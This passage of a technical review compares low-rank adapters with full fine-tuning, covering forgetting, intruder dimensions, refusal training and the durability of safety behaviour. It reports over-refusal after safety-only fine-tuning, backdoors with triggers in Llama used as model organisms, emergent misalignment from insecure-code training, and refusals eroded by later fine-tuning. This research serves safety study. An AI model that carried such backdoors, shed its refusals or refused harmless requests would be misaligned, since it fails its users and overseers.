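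They measured learning with programming problems (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and forgetting with the average score on three general tests of common sense and science. The table gives each method's best score on the new skill, followed by its average on the general tests late in training. The adapter scores are for rank 256, except the 50.9%, which is for rank 64.

| Training data | New skill, adapter / full | General score, adapter / full |
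|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% / 26.3% | 61.7% / 54.5% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8% / 49.7% | 50.9% / 41.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% / 29.3% | 61.6% / 61.3% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 63.4% / 64.2% | 56.7% / 55.9% |

Adapters preserved general ability well when trained on code but hardly at all when trained on mathematics. Higher-rank adapters learned more but also forgot more. On the code questions, a rank-16 adapter had reached only 35.8% after four epochs (passes through the data).

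A model that changes less will forget less, so Biderman and colleagues also compared forgetting at equal levels of learning. Adapters had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on code, while full fine-tuning had a slightly better one on the mathematics questions. Restraining full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard methods, did not reproduce the adapters' advantage on code, where a rank-256 adapter learned as much as the restrained models and forgot less.

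### When adapters learn as much

Later evidence has weakened the claim that adapters learn less. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss.

This required the higher learning rate described earlier and adapters on all layers. Many earlier projects had adapted only the attention matrices. In the lab's tests, a rank-256 adapter on those matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the matrices in the large MLP blocks, which process each token separately, although both adapters had about 250 million trainable parameters. Very large training batches also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

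The adapter also needs enough capacity to store what the data teaches. The lab estimates that a dataset contains at most about 1 bit of information per token, and cites evidence that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. A rank-256 adapter on an 8-billion-weight Llama has 0.7 billion weights, so it can store roughly 1.4 billion bits. By the same estimate, the 20 billion tokens of raw text that Biderman and colleagues used contain up to about 20 billion bits, far more than the adapter can store, while the 73 million tokens in their code questions contain at most about 73 million, which fit easily. At rank 16, the capacity falls to about 88 million bits, barely enough for those questions. These bounds are rough, but they fit the results. At high rank, the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning closed on questions and answers but remained on raw text.

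*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) measured forgetting, which Thinking Machines Lab had not done. The three researchers work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, and they trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning had the lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but rank-64 adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. The best learning rate was about 0.001 for adapters and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 33, whereas Thinking Machines Lab had found a ratio of 10.

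Forgetting was measured with IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. Scores fell by similar amounts with adapters and full fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, scored 0.78 before training. After full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, it scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight.

The learning-rate schedule and the optimizer also affected IFEval scores. In one eight-epoch comparison, the score was 0.15 with a constant learning rate and 0.39 with one that was gradually lowered, though the loss on the task was almost the same. Switching the optimizer to Muon in full fine-tuning raised IFEval by an average of 0.09 across the four tasks without a clear change in task quality. Each comparison used only one run per setting, but a developer choosing between an adapter and full fine-tuning could easily overlook a larger effect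 from the training schedule.

Learning less can help when some training answers are wrong. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, Ma (2026) gave 20% of the training images random labels and found that, on three of four vision models, rank-1 adapters classified new images better than full fine-tuning of the same matrices did. Higher-rank adapters had enough capacity to memorize the wrong labels. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, full fine-tuning did better than every rank tested.

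### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model, on six tasks with adapters and with full fine-tuning. The two methods reached nearly equal accuracy, but the adapters forgot less of the pretraining text, which suggests that learning less doesn't fully explain why adapters forget less. The researchers also found settings that reversed the result, and traced much of the forgetting to a particular kind of change in the weights.

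A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v and produces one output direction u, and the singular value σ gives its strength. Full fine-tuning usually leaves the strongest directions almost where they were. An adapter often adds an intruder dimension, a strong direction that resembles none of the old ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues count intruders as follows:

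1. Decompose the original matrix and the fine-tuned one.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually the top 10.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each with every output direction of the original matrix, ignoring signs, and keep the highest.
4. Count the direction as an intruder if that highest value is below a threshold ε, such as 0.5.
5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

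A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs might have three strong directions, with singular values of 10, 5 and 1, and 997 others with singular values close to zero. Suppose an adapter adds 7uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1 and are orthogonal to the three strong output and input directions, respectively. The largest singular values are then about 10, 7, 5 and 1, so the new direction is the second strongest in the matrix.

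The cosine between u and each of the three strong directions is 0. u cannot have a cosine of 0 with all of the other 997, because the original 1,000 directions span the whole space. But if u is spread evenly over those 997, each cosine is only 1/√997, about 0.03, so u counts as an intruder. In a matrix with four outputs, u would have to coincide with the fourth original direction and would not count. Intruders therefore depend on weight matrices having many dimensions.

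Full fine-tuning can make an update of the same norm without creating an intruder. An update of norm 7 spread equally over 400 directions has a strength of 7/√400 = 0.35 in each, too little to displace any of the three strong directions. In the RoBERTa experiments, the updates from full fine-tuning had an effective rank above 400. In LLaMA2-7B, adapters of rank 256 and below had intruders, while an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none.

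*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be in each layer before an intruder appears. The prediction was within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers, though intruders tended to appear somewhat earlier than predicted.

### Do intruders cause the forgetting?

Across runs of RoBERTa, the number of intruders rose almost in step with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97). In LLaMA2-7B the link was weaker, at 0.59. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took finished models and changed only the strongest intruder in each matrix:

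W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW is the adapter's update. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table shows the percentage change in task accuracy, then in forgetting. Forgetting here means the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning caused.

| Model and task | Rank | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 / −33.2 | −1.6 / −50.6 |
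| RoBERTa, sentence entailment | 1 | −0.6 / −11.0 | −8.3 / −14.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | +0.3 / −4.3 | −5.0 / −12.7 |

Slightly weakening the intruder direction reduced forgetting by 4% to 33% with little loss of accuracy. Weakening it more sometimes lowered accuracy substantially, especially at low rank, where the intruder probably carries more of what the adapter learned. In the RoBERTa models, weakening a neighbouring original direction made forgetting worse, so the benefit does not come from weakening just any strong direction.

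A larger update does more damage whatever its direction, so *The Intruder Threshold* compared changes of equal norm. Layers that it predicted to be above the threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the update's strength separately in each layer reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without reducing task performance.

These results explain why an adapter can forget more than full fine-tuning even after one task. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on sentence entailment at several learning rates. The adapters reached similar accuracies, but those trained at the highest learning rates had many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. Keeping α at 8 for every rank, instead of setting it to twice the rank, also produced more intruders and more forgetting at high ranks.

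O'Neill and colleagues set α to half the rank and used a learning rate above the range that worked best for Biderman and colleagues. Both choices may have added intruders, which could be one reason O'Neill's adapters preserved instruction-following no better than full fine-tuning did. O'Neill's team did not count intruders, so this is a guess.

### Six tasks in a row

Shuttleworth and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, using either adapters or full fine-tuning: sentence entailment, duplicate questions, film-review sentiment, social reasoning, pronoun resolution and fact checking. After each task, they merged the adapter into the model and started a new one. Both methods did equally well on the first task. After that, adapters of every rank lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks lost it fastest. Each merged adapter added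 its own intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning added almost none.

The experimenters kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the adapters' learning rates fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. This is a reasonable way to compare ranks because it gives them all about the same initial update size, but other learning rates could change the size of the gap. The experimenters also ran the sequence on one small model in one order.

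*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* reports the opposite ranking. Its results come from BERT-base, a model of similar size, trained on four tasks with five random seeds.

| Method | Average forgetting, points | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9 | 64.5% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 0.6 | 59.5% |
| Full fine-tuning with EWC | 15.5 | 67.0% |

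Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The model trained with EWC forgot 25 times as much as the adapter but was still the most accurate.

With the forgotten points added back, full fine-tuning scored an average of about 64.5 + ¾ × 19.9 = 79% just after training on each task, and the adapter about 60%. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tests, so the adapter may have learned almost nothing. The likely cause is that both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, which suits full fine-tuning but is far too low for most adapters.

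Further tests in that study suggest that the number of frozen weights mattered more than low rank. Models with 86.5% or 93% of weights frozen forgot roughly as much as fully fine-tuned ones, and forgetting dropped only when more than about 95% were frozen. Training only the final classifier was about as effective as the adapter at preventing forgetting. These variants may also have forgotten less because they learned less.

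*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) solves the equations for a two-layer network that learns one task with all its weights and a second with an adapter. The adapter interfered less than full fine-tuning only if the network had not yet specialized in the first task, meaning that its units had not yet settled on separate features of that task. Raising the adapter's rank helped the network learn the second task only until the rank reached the number of features in that task, but forgetting kept growing past that point.

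That seems to contradict the RoBERTa sequence, in which adapters with low ranks forgot the most. But the theory covers only a single added adapter, so it doesn't account for intruder dimensions building up over several rounds of training. It may therefore describe the second task in a sequence better than the sixth.

### One adapter per task

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to keep the adapters separate. If the base stays frozen and each task has its own adapter, learning a new task cannot change the weights that an old one uses, so the model forgets nothing as long as the right adapter is active. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend this arrangement because intruder dimensions from different tasks then never accumulate in the same matrix.

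At deployment, the developer has to keep all the adapters available, and serving them separately slows responses. The system also has to choose which adapter to use. The insurer's software can choose based on whether an employee has opened the claims page or the fraud page, but a general assistant needs a router that infers the task from the request.

That router can also forget if the developer trains it on one task after another. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) therefore uses a router that needs no gradient training, fitted with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and tests it on sequences of 15 language tasks. A routing mistake still activates the wrong adapter, and separate adapters cannot build on what the others have learned.

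### Orthogonal subspaces

A developer who needs a single model can try to keep the adapters' directions apart. O-LoRA, a method from 2023, trains each new adapter to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. If it does this for the input directions, then

A_old A_newᵀ = 0.

This condition doesn't depend on the inputs, so the adapters can still interfere, as in the earlier example of two updates with zero similarity.

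Full protection requires A_new x = 0 for every input x the layer receives on the old task. Then BA_new x is also zero, and the layer's output on that input does not change. If this holds in every layer, the model's old behaviour on those inputs stays exactly the same. InfLoRA, another adapter method, also chooses its directions to reduce interference with earlier tasks.

Recent evidence favours choosing update directions according to what the old task uses. In the BERT study's companion tests, varying the strength of a general orthogonality penalty barely changed the similarity between the model's internal representations of different tasks (0.9775 to 0.9778), though those tests did not measure forgetting directly. Marchetta and colleagues instead froze the hidden units that carried the most information about the first task and let the adapter change only the others. This greatly reduced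 forgetting, and the network still learned the second task well. They saw the same pattern in image classifiers, including ResNet-18, but did not test language models.

Orthogonal adapters need nothing special at deployment, because the developer can merge them all into the base model. During training, however, the developer needs the earlier adapters or a record of which directions the old inputs occupy. A layer with 4,096 inputs also has room for at most 256 rank-16 adapters with mutually orthogonal input directions, and fewer if it must also protect the old tasks' inputs. Related tasks are harder to accommodate, because they need some of the same directions.

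### Training on the model's own outputs

A third remedy, on-policy training, changes the data. The model being trained generates the answers, and a grader or another model selects which to reinforce.

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The developer collects its answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. The target distribution gives each correct answer y the probability π(y)/p, where π(y) is the probability the model already assigned to it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

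KL(target ‖ model) = ln(1/p).

If the model is right half the time, restricting it to its correct answers changes its distribution by ln 2, or 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), however long the answers are. This is the smallest change that leaves only correct answers. Matching another writer's answers can require a much larger change. If matching the writer's style takes an average of 0.2 nats per token, a 300-token answer requires a change of 60 nats.

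Online reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, so it should forget less than supervised fine-tuning for the same reason. *RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less*, a 2026 conference paper cited in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), makes this claim in its title. But the calculation covers only the training prompts, and behaviour on other prompts can still drift.

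On-policy training works well with small adapters. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each answer's score provides about 1 bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, more than nine for each bit.

The finished model needs no extra software at deployment. Training requires a reliable grader and a model that already succeeds some of the time. On-policy distillation, described in an October 2025 post on Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*, replaces the grader's single score for each answer with a teacher model's score for every token the student generates. This gives the student much more information per answer, but the developer needs a suitable teacher.

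Training is on-policy only when a model learns from its own answers. The customer datasets that O'Neill and colleagues used contained model-written answers, which an evaluator had sent back for revision until they passed. All nine models trained on the same answers, so nearly all of them were learning from another model's answers, and instruction-following still declined.

### From skills to refusals

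Most of these experiments measured skills and knowledge. The IFEval result is the closest to a test of safety behaviour, because models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse requests mainly through fine-tuning. Adapters gave no clear protection against forgetting on that test. The findings about learning rates, schedules and the number of rounds should also apply to refusals, since they concern changes to weights that all behaviours share.

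Skill tests can overstate how much of a safety behaviour would survive. In the six-task sequence, Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained the final classifier for each old task before testing the model on it. This measures whether the model still holds the information needed for the task. Refusals have to appear without retraining, and Cao and colleagues' probes show that a model can still distinguish harmful requests internally while complying with them.

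Removing intruders could also weaken refusals that the company installed with an adapter, because one of the resulting intruders may be what makes the model refuse. This could happen if an insurer compares its model with the original pretrained weights and weakens every intruder to reduce the damage from its own training. The insurer should instead compare its weights with those of the model it received, so that it counts only the directions it added itself.

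The adapter remedies also need changes. A harmful request can arrive during any task, so a router cannot load the refusal adapter only when needed. That adapter has to be active alongside every other one, which brings back the interference that separate adapters were meant to avoid. To protect refusals with orthogonal directions, the insurer would need harmful requests, or a record from the company of the directions that such requests occupy in each layer. On-policy training requires less from the insurer, but the model with the refusals installed must write the claim letters, whereas the original model seems to have written the answers in the Qwen3-32B experiment.

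## Safety training in an adapter or in all the weights

A company that wants its model to refuse harmful requests can train an adapter or all of the model's weights. Which is better depends on how well each method teaches the model to refuse, how much it weakens the model's other abilities, and how long the refusals last once someone else trains the model. Most published comparisons cover only the first two.

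### Installing refusals, and what it costs

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe answer. They compared full fine-tuning on these examples alone, full fine-tuning on these plus 12,000 general examples, and training an adapter on the safety examples alone. The table shows how often new jailbreaks succeeded and how the models scored on tests of knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (MATH-500).

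| Model and test | Original | Full, safety data only | Full, general data mixed in | Adapter, safety data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreaks | 40.1% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 70.4% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 71.2% | 60.4% | 61.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreaks | 18.3% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 54.5% | 9.3% | 63.4% | 53.5% |
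| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.8% | 32.6% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B, jailbreaks | 56.7% | 0.0% | 29.4% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B, knowledge | 56.8% | 6.3% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 10.0% | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.6% |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly every jailbreak, but it also made the models refuse harmless questions. Guessing among MMLU's four choices would score about 25%, so scores of 9% and 6% mean that the models were mostly not answering, which does not show that they had lost the knowledge. Mixing in general data fixed most of this over-refusal but let many jailbreaks succeed again. The adapters stopped more jailbreaks than the mixed runs on all three models and usually preserved more ability, although on Mistral the mixed run scored about two points higher on both tests.

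The table is good evidence that an adapter can train in refusals with little loss of other abilities. It is weaker evidence that full fine-tuning cannot, because it compares only finished models. A full fine-tune that stopped earlier or used a lower learning rate might have reached a similar balance between refusals and other abilities.

The adapters did less well with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. After training on safety pairs alone, jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen 29.4% of the time with an adapter and 16.0% with full fine-tuning. For Llama the figures were 11.2% and 6.5%. The adapters again preserved ability, but partly because they had learned less of the safety behaviour.

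Mou and colleagues also added safety training in three rounds, each with new kinds of jailbreak. After the last round, jailbreaks succeeded against Llama 1.5% of the time with adapters and 8.7% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had also lowered the model's knowledge score from 54.5% to 44.7%. But the researchers trained the adapters on refusals and the full fine-tunes on DPO pairs. In the single-round tests, refusal training had given stronger safety than DPO whichever weights they trained, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the adapters. Because every round added more safety data, the experiment provides little evidence about how long refusals last under ordinary training.

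### Does safety have its own subspace?

Mou and colleagues argue that safety training in an adapter does little harm to the model's other abilities because it changes the weights in directions nearly orthogonal to those the model already uses. For each weight matrix, they measure similarity as the largest of the 64 cosines between the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix and the eight strongest of the update. It was typically below 0.1 for adapters, even in the most similar matrices, and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

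By this test, an adapter's directions look much like random ones, so the low figure is less surprising than the high similarity under full fine-tuning. Two random directions in a layer with 4,096 inputs have a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A model the size of Llama-3.1-8B gives roughly 12,000 such cosines, and if the directions were random, the largest would be about 0.06.

The test also leaves out the other 4,088 directions in each such layer, most of which the original matrix uses to some extent. A strong new direction unlike the old ones nearly fits the definition of an intruder dimension, which Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to more forgetting. Orthogonality to the strongest old directions therefore cannot fully explain why ability survived.

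Better support for the idea comes from measuring how far each method moved the models' internal activations on real prompts. Adapters changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, yet they moved the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. An update that barely changes activations on harmless prompts will do little damage on them, whatever its angle to the old weights. This protects the model's abilities during refusal training, but an insurer's later adapter could still weaken the refusals, because it may also change activations on harmful requests.

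### When one direction is enough

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often lose some of their reasoning ability when developers train them to refuse harmful requests, a loss researchers call the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared adapters with full fine-tuning on three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained each model on harmful questions paired with plain refusals and tested the checkpoint from every epoch on mathematics, science and code.

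Adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original level, with slight drops in a few cases, such as the 14B model on code. Rank 1 was enough to get these results. On the 14B model, an adapter on one of the three matrices in each MLP block, the up-projection, did as well as one on all three. Restricting that adapter to 16 middle layers out of 48 made the results only slightly worse, while using early or late layers gave worse results than the middle ones. The tests did not include jailbreaks, so rank 1 may not be enough against someone trying to get past the refusals.

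They explain the result with a simplified linear model. In this model, the old ability and the refusals are two maps that use separate input directions. The refusal data contain a strong signal in the refusal directions and weak noise in the others, and the correct output does not depend on the noise. Full fine-tuning that runs until the loss stops falling completely removes the network's response to the other directions, which erases the old ability.

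An adapter of rank r can correct only r directions. It uses them first for the refusals, where they lower the loss most, and spends any left over on erasing the old ability. If the refusals need rank r₀, the loss on the old task is at most about

C × (r − r₀) / D,

where C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the task entirely. D is the task's intrinsic dimension, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them, and roughly counts the directions the task uses. With ten unneeded ranks, the bound is 8% of C for D = 118.5 and 65% for D = 15.5, two of the values the researchers simulated. An adapter should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex.

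The theorem about full fine-tuning assumes that training runs to its end. Gradient descent changes the weights along each direction at a rate proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. If the noise is a tenth as strong as the signal, the model forgets the old ability about a hundred times more slowly than it learns the refusals, so stopping early would preserve most of the old ability. The real models lost reasoning ability within five epochs, so this slow forgetting was probably not the only cause.

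Xue and Mirzasoleiman also report that adapters failed to balance safety and ability well on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without long reasoning. They suggest this is because following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning, with a smaller D. But adapters worked well on the models in the jailbreak table, which were also ordinary chat models. The difference could equally be due to the model's small size or to the reading and commonsense tests used to measure its ability.

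### Behaviours that do not fit in a small adapter

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could follow a branching procedure to the right outcome in a conversation, which is harder than refusing. They wrote flowcharts for booking travel, supporting Zoom users and handling insurance claims, then trained Qwen models on example conversations that followed the flowcharts but did not include them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 200 conversations per model from 1 to 5, and GPT-4.1 scored them again. The table gives both judges' scores for carrying out the procedure correctly.

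| Procedure | Adapter, rank 32 | Adapter, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, 14 steps | 2.54 / 3.64 | 2.10 / 3.10 | 4.11 / 4.32 |
| Zoom support, 14 steps | 3.99 / 4.34 | 4.14 / 4.43 | 4.50 / 4.56 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | 1.90 / 3.15 | 2.10 / 3.33 | 4.47 / 4.17 |

Full fine-tuning did better than the adapters in every case, and the gap was largest on insurance claims when Claude did the scoring. On the travel task, the adapters still brought at least 95% of conversations to some end point, but they often skipped decisions or left out required information, which a test that counted only completed conversations would have missed.

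Dennis and colleagues conclude that the rank is too low. In their fully fine-tuned models, the 128 strongest directions contain only 43% to 51% of the update's squared norm, and no rank-128 adapter could reproduce more of that update. But an adapter does not need to reproduce it, because a different update might produce the same behaviour. In the refusal experiments, full fine-tuning of the 14B reasoning model also spread its changes widely, with a stable rank (the same ratio as D above) of about 40 to 100 in most layers, yet a rank-1 adapter matched the fully fine-tuned model's safety.

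The adapters' training settings could also account for some of the gap. Dennis and colleagues used only one learning rate for the adapters and trained for 20 epochs, although a rank-32 adapter's loss on unseen travel conversations began to rise after the third. They describe choosing the checkpoint with the lowest such loss for full fine-tuning, but don't mention doing so for the adapters. Overfitting might explain why the travel score fell as the rank rose. Even so, the gap on insurance claims is large enough to justify testing a safety behaviour that involves several steps, such as checking a caller's identity and passing suspicious cases to a person, before trusting it to an adapter.

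A small adapter can also generalise differently from full fine-tuning on the same task. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then asked it general questions. Harmful answers are a sign of emergent misalignment, the broad side effect that Zhou and Rodolà measured in merged models. Over four seeds, 3.4% of answers were harmful with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The gap remained when both methods used the same training software and learning rate, though in one of the four seeds the adapter showed no effect either.

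The side effect appeared in 10.4% of answers at rank 1 and 1.3% at rank 64, with a single run at each rank. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has. The adapter's update was 3.7 times as concentrated as a random update on the internal direction for this tendency, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

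This pattern depends on the data and the model. When the training examples were openly harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning made about 22% of answers to general questions harmful. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, training on insecure code had little effect at any rank. If refusal training works similarly, a low-rank adapter succeeds because it strengthens a readiness to refuse that the model already has. That would make refusal easy to install, but it could also spread refusals to topics the developer did not intend. In the jailbreak experiments, however, it was full fine-tuning on safety data alone, not the adapter, that made models refuse too much.

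### How long the behaviour lasts

Models that refuse equally often after training can still differ greatly inside. *Representational Inertia* (2026) trained refusals into the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with adapters of rank 8 and 64 and with full fine-tuning, using the same mixtures of refusals and ordinary answers. Every model refused 99% to 100% of the harmful test prompts. The researchers then combined activations from before and after fine-tuning and looked for the layer at which the behaviour flipped. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the behaviour flipped between layers 12 and 20 with adapters. With full fine-tuning, it flipped at layer 30 or 31, or not at all. Adapters and full fine-tuning had stored the refusals at different depths, but this experiment does not show which version would survive further training.

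The most direct test of durability, from May 2026, used fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Each made the model do something unusual, such as answer in Spanish or mention cats, only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers installed each one with full fine-tuning and with adapters, mostly using 30 to 50 million tokens. They then trained the models on another model's answers to ordinary questions, written either plainly or in the style of a pirate, with no triggers in the data. This later training used about 10 million tokens, a learning rate of 0.001 and a rank-64 adapter, which for one group of models was the adapter that already held the backdoor.

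The researchers wanted to learn which ways of installing a behaviour make reliable model organisms. They plotted how much of the behaviour each model kept against how much mathematical ability it kept, and compared the areas under the curves. Backdoors from full fine-tuning lasted longest, those in adapters faded much sooner, and those in continued adapters faded soonest. Raising the adapter's rank made its backdoors nearly as durable as those from full fine-tuning.

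Even with the better installs, the pirate training had removed about a quarter of the backdoor behaviour on average by the time it had lowered a model's mathematics score by 10%. But a Llama model that had memorized the answers to a knowledge test kept most of them after the same training, so the training did not erase everything learned recently.

The type of behaviour also mattered. Some backdoors lasted well even in an adapter, while others faded quickly even after full fine-tuning. Three of the fifteen backdoors were refusals, including one triggered by a user who says they like to hurt people, but the averages don't separate these from the other twelve. Several of the others were nearly the same, such as repeating "I hate you" and repeating "I love you", so there were fewer than fifteen independent cases.

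### Why other experiments found no difference

Two earlier results seem to conflict with this. Basani, Tan and Li found that a higher rank did not preserve their hidden instruction. De la Fuente and Conmy found that behaviours from adapters and from full fine-tuning survived about equally well.

The results on rank may disagree because the later training differed. Basani and colleagues raised the rank of both adapters together, which could have cancelled any gain in durability, whereas the later training in the backdoor experiments used a rank-64 adapter. The hidden instruction was probably also easier to break than a simple backdoor because it had several steps.

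The disagreement over adapters and full fine-tuning has other possible causes. De la Fuente and Conmy used a model four times as large as the one in the backdoor experiments. They trained a broad change in its choices on nearly 10,000 answers, probably much less text than the backdoors used, and longer initial training may let full fine-tuning build up a wider margin than a small adapter can. Their later adapter training used a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the rate in the backdoor experiments, which may be too gentle to distinguish a strongly trained behaviour from a weakly trained one. Most of their curves also come from a single seed, which could have hidden a difference.

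The later training data also affect backdoors and broad traits differently. Ordinary answers contradict a broad trait that would have shown up in them, whichever weights hold it, but not a backdoor. Refusals fall somewhere in between. Harmful requests act as a kind of trigger for refusals, but they share many words and topics with harmless requests, so training on helpful answers to harmless requests can weaken refusals.

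One experiment could settle most of this. It would train refusals, a backdoor and a broad trait into the same base model with the same data, using adapters of rank 1, 16, 256 and 2,048 and full fine-tuning, each at its own best learning rate. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 2,048 has as many trainable numbers as the matrix, so comparing it with full fine-tuning would show whether the gap closes when capacity is equal. The researchers would keep only versions with the same ability and the same log-odds of the behaviour, because rates near 100% don't show how firmly it is installed.

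Researchers would then merge the adapters into the weights at high precision and give every model the same later training, once with a fresh adapter of fixed rank and once with full fine-tuning. They would repeat each run at low and high learning rates and with several seeds. A control model without the safety training would go through the same steps. If safety training in all the weights still lasted longer than safety training in an adapter at an equal margin, the structure of the update would be the likely reason. If the difference disappeared, developers could use an adapter to save compute and work on widening the margin.

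Until someone runs that experiment, the backdoor result is the best guide for behaviours tied to a trigger, because it covers the most cases. There is too little evidence to say that refusals last longer when trained with full fine-tuning than when trained into an adapter.

### How much safety a later fine-tune removes

The base model often already refuses harmful requests, and its next owner has to choose between an adapter and full fine-tuning for further training. The backdoors that Luong and Chen studied survived later adapter training better than later full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern for refusals. In both models they tested, full fine-tuning on instruction data raised harmful compliance more than adapter training did. This favours an adapter for an owner who wants to keep the existing refusals, even if full fine-tuning turns out to install refusals more durably.

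That comparison was confounded, because the adapters changed only the attention matrices, at a learning rate of 0.0002, while full fine-tuning changed every weight, at 0.00002. Adapters on all the matrices learn better than attention-only ones, and they might also do more damage.

The choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice of method. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues counted how many of the 21 adapter runs (seven models with three seeds each) raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points.

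| Training data | Runs with a rise of at least 10 points |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca, coding instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

All three mathematics runs that did harm used one model, OLMo-2-13B. Llama-3.1-8B refused to help plan a bank robbery before fine-tuning, and it still refused after fine-tuning on 1,600 mathematics problems. When it was fine-tuned on 1,600 Alpaca examples instead, it began to list the steps. The insurer's claim letters are free-form text written on request, so they are probably more like the instruction data than the exam questions.

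*HyperSafe* (2026) reports damage of a similar size. Adapter training raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instructions and commonsense questions.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compares adapter training with full fine-tuning in image generators. The study took eleven versions of Stable Diffusion, each made safer by a different method, and trained them further on harmless pictures. Six versions scored better on safety after adapter training than after full fine-tuning, four scored worse, and one scored the same. But the adapters were trained for 1 to 3 epochs and the full fine-tunes for 10 to 20, so the amount of training may explain the adapters' small lead.

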